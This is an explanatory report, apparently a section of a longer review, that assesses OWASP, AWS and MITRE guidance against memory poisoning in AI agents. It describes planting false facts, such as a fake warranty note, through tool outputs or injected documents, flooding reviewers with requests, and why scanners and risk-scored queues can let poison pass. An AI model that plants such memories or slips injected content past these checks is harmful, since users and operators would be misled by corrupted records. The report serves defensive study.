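OWASP also recommends limiting how long a system keeps sensitive memories, taking snapshots for restoring an earlier state, and sending alerts when something rewrites memory unusually often.

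Of OWASP's recommendations, the truth check most directly addresses false-fact poison. The manufacturer's terms give a two-year warranty, so a check against them would show that the five-year claim is false. But OWASP does not specify how certain the check must be, or what the system should do when no trusted source covers the subject, such as the number of playlists a user has.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives more practical instructions in *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs*. It warns against checking only what users type, because text also enters memory through tool outputs, messages from other agents, and the summaries that a system makes when it consolidates older records. It recommends three checks for all of these routes:

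1. A format check rejects data of the wrong type, over-long text and records with missing fields.
2. A scanner looks for prompt injection and forbidden topics. AWS recommends its own product, Bedrock Guardrails.
3. A context check looks for content that does not fit the agent's current task.

The system then blocks and logs clearly harmful text, and sends unclear cases to a person, along with a record of the agent, session, time and source. The context check might flag a stray warranty remark in a note about descaling, but AWS does not explain how to build such a check.

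AWS suggests running the scanner when text first arrives and again before consolidation, and says the second run "catches anything that made it past the first check". That is too optimistic, because the same scanner will usually miss the same things if the text has not changed. If a model has rewritten the text between scans, there may be fewer warning signs left to find.

According to the page, customers are also responsible for preventing prompt injection in AWS's memory service. By default, the service filters personal data out of long-term records, but customers have to add injection checks themselves. Anthropic, by contrast, fixed MemoryTrap in the product, so customers only had to install the new version.

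MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, includes memory poisoning in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Another MITRE catalogue, D3FEND, links attacks to defences through the files, accounts and other digital objects that both involve. Its page on this attack, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, lists no such objects yet, and MITRE invites readers to contribute some. A security team can use MITRE's entry to classify an incident but will not find a recommended defence there.

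### Evidence for the recommendations

Neither the OWASP playbook nor the AWS page reports how well its measures work. The closest evidence comes from the experiments and proofs in earlier sections.

| Recommendation | Closest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scan candidate memories (OWASP, AWS) | Controlled tests on known injections | In Karunanidhi's test, the scanner refused none of 360 plain false statements |
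| Record each memory's source (OWASP) | Experiments and proofs by several teams | They assume that the platform labels sources correctly |
| Save lasting memories only from trusted sources (OWASP) | Karunanidhi's ranking test, where accuracy fell to 4.2% when all the evidence was untrusted | It ranked untrusted memories lower and did not refuse them |
| Check new facts against trusted sources (OWASP) | Kwon's test, where a staff directory stopped agents from wrongly granting access | The agent used the directory when it acted, not when it saved the memory |
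| Have several agents validate a change (OWASP) | A bound and a small trial by Jiang and colleagues | Reviewers may share a blind spot |
| Send unclear writes to a person (AWS) | Motwani's test of a similar confirmation step | A simulated user always knew the right answer |
| Restore an earlier snapshot (OWASP) | 272 successful restorations by Cui and colleagues | Someone has to notice the fault first, and later good memories are lost |
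| Limit how long memories last (OWASP) | *Trojan Hippo Bench*, where poison still worked after 100 or more sessions | This shows the danger of keeping poison, not the benefit of deleting memories early |

The recommendation to check every route into memory has indirect support. Dash and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often through some routes than others, and MemoryTrap used a route that few operators would think to watch. An alert for frequent changes would detect an attacker who rewrites memory repeatedly, but it would miss the false warranty note, which takes only one write.

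OWASP also warns that an attacker can send human reviewers so many requests that they start approving them without care. It therefore recommends sorting the queue by risk and approving low-risk items automatically. This saves reviewers' time, but the risk score then determines whether a person checks an item at all. A scanner that finds nothing wrong with "Warranty: five years" would probably give it a low score, and the system would approve the note without human review.

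### How organisations test and promote their own tools

Many of the people who write this guidance work for companies that sell AI or security products. In describing how it produced the Top 10 for agents, OWASP (2025) thanks contributors from Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and Zenity, an AI security company. One person wrote the post on MemoryTrap, took part in Cisco's research and co-leads OWASP's entry on memory poisoning. These contributors know deployed systems well, and outsiders could hardly write such guidance without them, but their agreement on a measure is not independent evidence that it works.

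OWASP also publishes a tool, Agent Memory Guard, as the reference implementation for its entry on memory poisoning. The tool checks text when an agent writes it to memory and again when the agent reads it back. Help Net Security reports that the project selected the 40 attacks in its benchmark by hand. People who design both a defence and its test can easily overlook the same attack in both.

Promotion can overstate results from small tests. The tool had no false positives on 15 harmless samples, but Kiteworks, a data security company, writes that this means the tool never blocks legitimate memory operations.

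### Why incident counts reveal little about missed poison

OWASP also keeps a Top 10 for applications built on language models in general. For the August 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) drew on real incidents as well as expert opinion. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by the security company Invicti, the collection held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough information to classify.

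Practitioners ranked prompt injection the top LLM risk for the third time, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, which includes errors a model makes without an attacker, ranked far higher by recorded incidents than in the practitioners' vote.

Neither ranking shows how common memory poisoning is. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws that people have found and reported in software products. A false warranty period in one company's notes is not a software flaw, and the company has little reason to publicise it. A low count could mean that such poisoning is rare or that people seldom notice it.

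People might not notice poisoning, or might not report it. *Hidden in Memory*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes fabricated memories about a user that stay dormant and then resurface in several later conversations. By then, the user may not connect a strange answer with a document the assistant read weeks before. A customer who receives a free repair because of a false warranty note is unlikely to complain.

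An operator's own records have the same gap. AWS recommends counting the writes that the system passes, blocks and quarantines, with an alarm when rejections rise. That alarm can reveal an attack that the scanner recognises, but poison that the scanner misses counts as a pass. If 9,950 of 10,000 writes pass, the totals are the same whether none of those 9,950 were poisoned or 500 were.

An operator could learn more by checking a random sample of the writes that passed. If a reviewer examines 300 and finds no poison, the operator can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of all the writes that passed are poisoned, because at a rate of 1% a sample that size would be clean only about one time in twenty. That still allows for up to 99 poisoned entries among the 9,950.

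The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every poisoned entry. If the reviewer would miss half of them, the limit doubles to 2%, or 199 entries.
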